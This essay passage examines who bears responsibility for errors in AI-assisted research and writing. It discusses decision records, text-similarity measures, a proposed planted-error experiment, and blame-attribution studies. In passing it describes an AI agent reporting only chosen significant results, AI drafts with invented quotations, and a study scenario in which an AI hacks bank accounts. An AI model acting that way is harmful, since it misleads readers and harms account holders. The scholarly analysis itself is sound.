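A lawyer can look up a quotation in a few minutes, but scientists face a harder problem when AI also chooses the data, runs the analyses and selects the results. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible for harmful errors. Pennock's position formally closes this gap by keeping authors accountable, but it doesn't ensure that they can find the errors.

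If an AI agent tests for 200 relationships that don't exist, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about ten will appear significant by chance. If it then writes a paper about only the three most interesting ones, the paper will mislead readers even if every number and citation is correct. An author who checks only the finished text won't discover the other 197 tests.

This is a good reason to record what AI did during the work. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals ask authors whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and argues for a short record that others can check. Robert Braun likewise argues in a September 2026 essay for *Nature* that saying "AI was used" is no longer enough, according to *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, a summary by his research institute,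 IHS. His proposed framework, CRediT-AI, would specify where AI shaped each human contribution while leaving researchers responsible for the claims.

A detailed record of AI use would help readers decide what to check, and would inform co-authors, who may not know that a colleague used AI to find sources. But authors can also use it to shift blame to the AI, as they can by naming the AI in a byline. If authors disclose that AI compiled the references, readers know where errors are likely, but the authors still chose to publish those references without checking them.

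### What text similarity can reveal about checking

Few researchers can watch writers verify a draft, but they can easily compare the draft with the final text. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* did this with four measures of similarity. The simplest, the Jaccard score, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

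*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* measures how much of the AI's wording people used, not whether they checked it. Suppose AI writes, "The court rejected the claim in 1998", but the correct year is 1989. A writer who looks up the case and corrects only the year gets a score of 1, the same as if they had copied the sentence unchanged, because the paper's software counts only letters and ignores numbers. A writer who doesn't check the year but rewords the sentence as "Judges threw out that argument in 1998" scores about 0.1 and keeps the error.

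The researchers also checked the AI suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no planted errors to find. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used the suggestion, but that could have been reasonable. The paper distinguishes between adopting AI text and relying on it too much.

Similarity to AI text can become a misleading target for writers. One proposed writing tool displays live bars that rise as a draft becomes more like the AI text. In a test with four students, one tried to lower the bars, while another saw that there was room to use more AI text. Rewording a false claim would lower the bars without correcting the claim.

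Similarity is more useful when researchers already know which sentences are wrong, because they can then see whether each false claim remains, even in different words. A log of which sources the writer opened would be better evidence of checking, although opening a source doesn't prove that the writer read it.

### How to measure the errors that writers catch

Court records contain the errors that lawyers missed but not the ones they caught. An experiment with planted errors can measure both. Rismani and colleagues planted language mistakes of a kind that people can spot by reading, but an invented quotation can look normal until someone opens the source.

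In an experiment, researchers could give 300 professionals the same short report with links to its sources and ask them to prepare it for publication. The report could contain eight errors: two sources that don't exist, two false quotations from real sources, two wrong figures and two conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that AI had written the draft, and tell the others that a colleague had. Because the drafts are identical, a difference in the number of errors caught would come from what people believed about the author.

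The draft report should also contain some surprising claims that are true. Otherwise, a participant could get a perfect score by deleting every sentence that seems doubtful. Another randomly chosen group could write the report from the same sources without a draft. Counting the errors in both groups' final texts would show whether starting from a faulty draft leads to more errors than writing without one.

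High catch rates can still leave most documents with an error. If someone has an 80% chance of catching each of the eight errors independently, the chance of missing at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

The researchers should therefore report the share of error-free documents as well as the average share of errors caught. If the share of errors each person catches has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a study with two groups of 150 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between the group averages.

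The experiment could also test the rule that the Fifth Circuit rejected. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants in each group to certify, before they start, that they will check every source. If these participants caught no more errors than the others, the certificate would do little for accuracy, though it might still make punishment easier.

### How observers divide the blame

Courts hold the person who signs responsible, but other observers may also blame the AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and the US about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal (making money) and the means (hacking). The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

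| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Giving the AI a choice of means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. A lawyer who asks for a persuasive brief and receives invented quotations seems closest to the middle row, because she chose a legitimate goal and the AI used bad means. But the user in the story had no draft to inspect before the harm occurred, while the lawyer can read the brief before deciding whether to file it, so observers might blame her more.

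Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined what happens when people blame AI but can't hold it legally responsible. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. Participants divided fault between the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't bear legal fault.

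About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Several of them initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company simply took over the AI's fault, its share would rise to 55%. If the other three shares instead grew in proportion, the user's share would become

$$\frac{35}{100-15} \approx 41\%$$

One participant assigned 25% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though none of the fault now went to the company's AI.

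In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share rose noticeably. This figure includes people who kept the other three shares in the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself show a serious failure to hold companies responsible. In 27%, the victim's or the user's share rose more than proportional growth would explain. For the user alone, the two figures are 49% and 17%. No comparison group answered a second time without the new legal information, so some of these changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

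None of these cases closely matches that of a writer who puts her name on a false statement. *The Bot Made Me Do It* (Magni and Tang, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer, although it concerns a spreadsheet. Magni and Tang asked 341 business students in Singapore to imagine preparing a presentation with financial data from a colleague called Alex. Alex had had help with the spreadsheet from either ChatGPT or a friend, and it was either correct or full of obvious mistakes.

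The students held Alex more responsible when ChatGPT had helped than when a friend had (5.20 against 4.87, or about 0.3 standard deviations). Magni and Tang conclude that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. They estimate that higher perceived responsibility made the penalty about 0.10 points larger on a seven-point scale, while the published correlations imply that the mistakes themselves lowered Alex's evaluation by about 1.1 points. The effect of perceived responsibility is also less certain because the researchers asked students about responsibility instead of assigning it at random.

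The results may differ because observers care about who delivers the faulty work. In the bank story, the AI caused the loss directly, while Alex handed the mistakes to a colleague who had to rely on them. Someone who publishes an AI draft is more like Alex. Readers may therefore hold her more responsible for an error than they would if a friend had helped her, even though she may feel less responsible for a draft that AI wrote.
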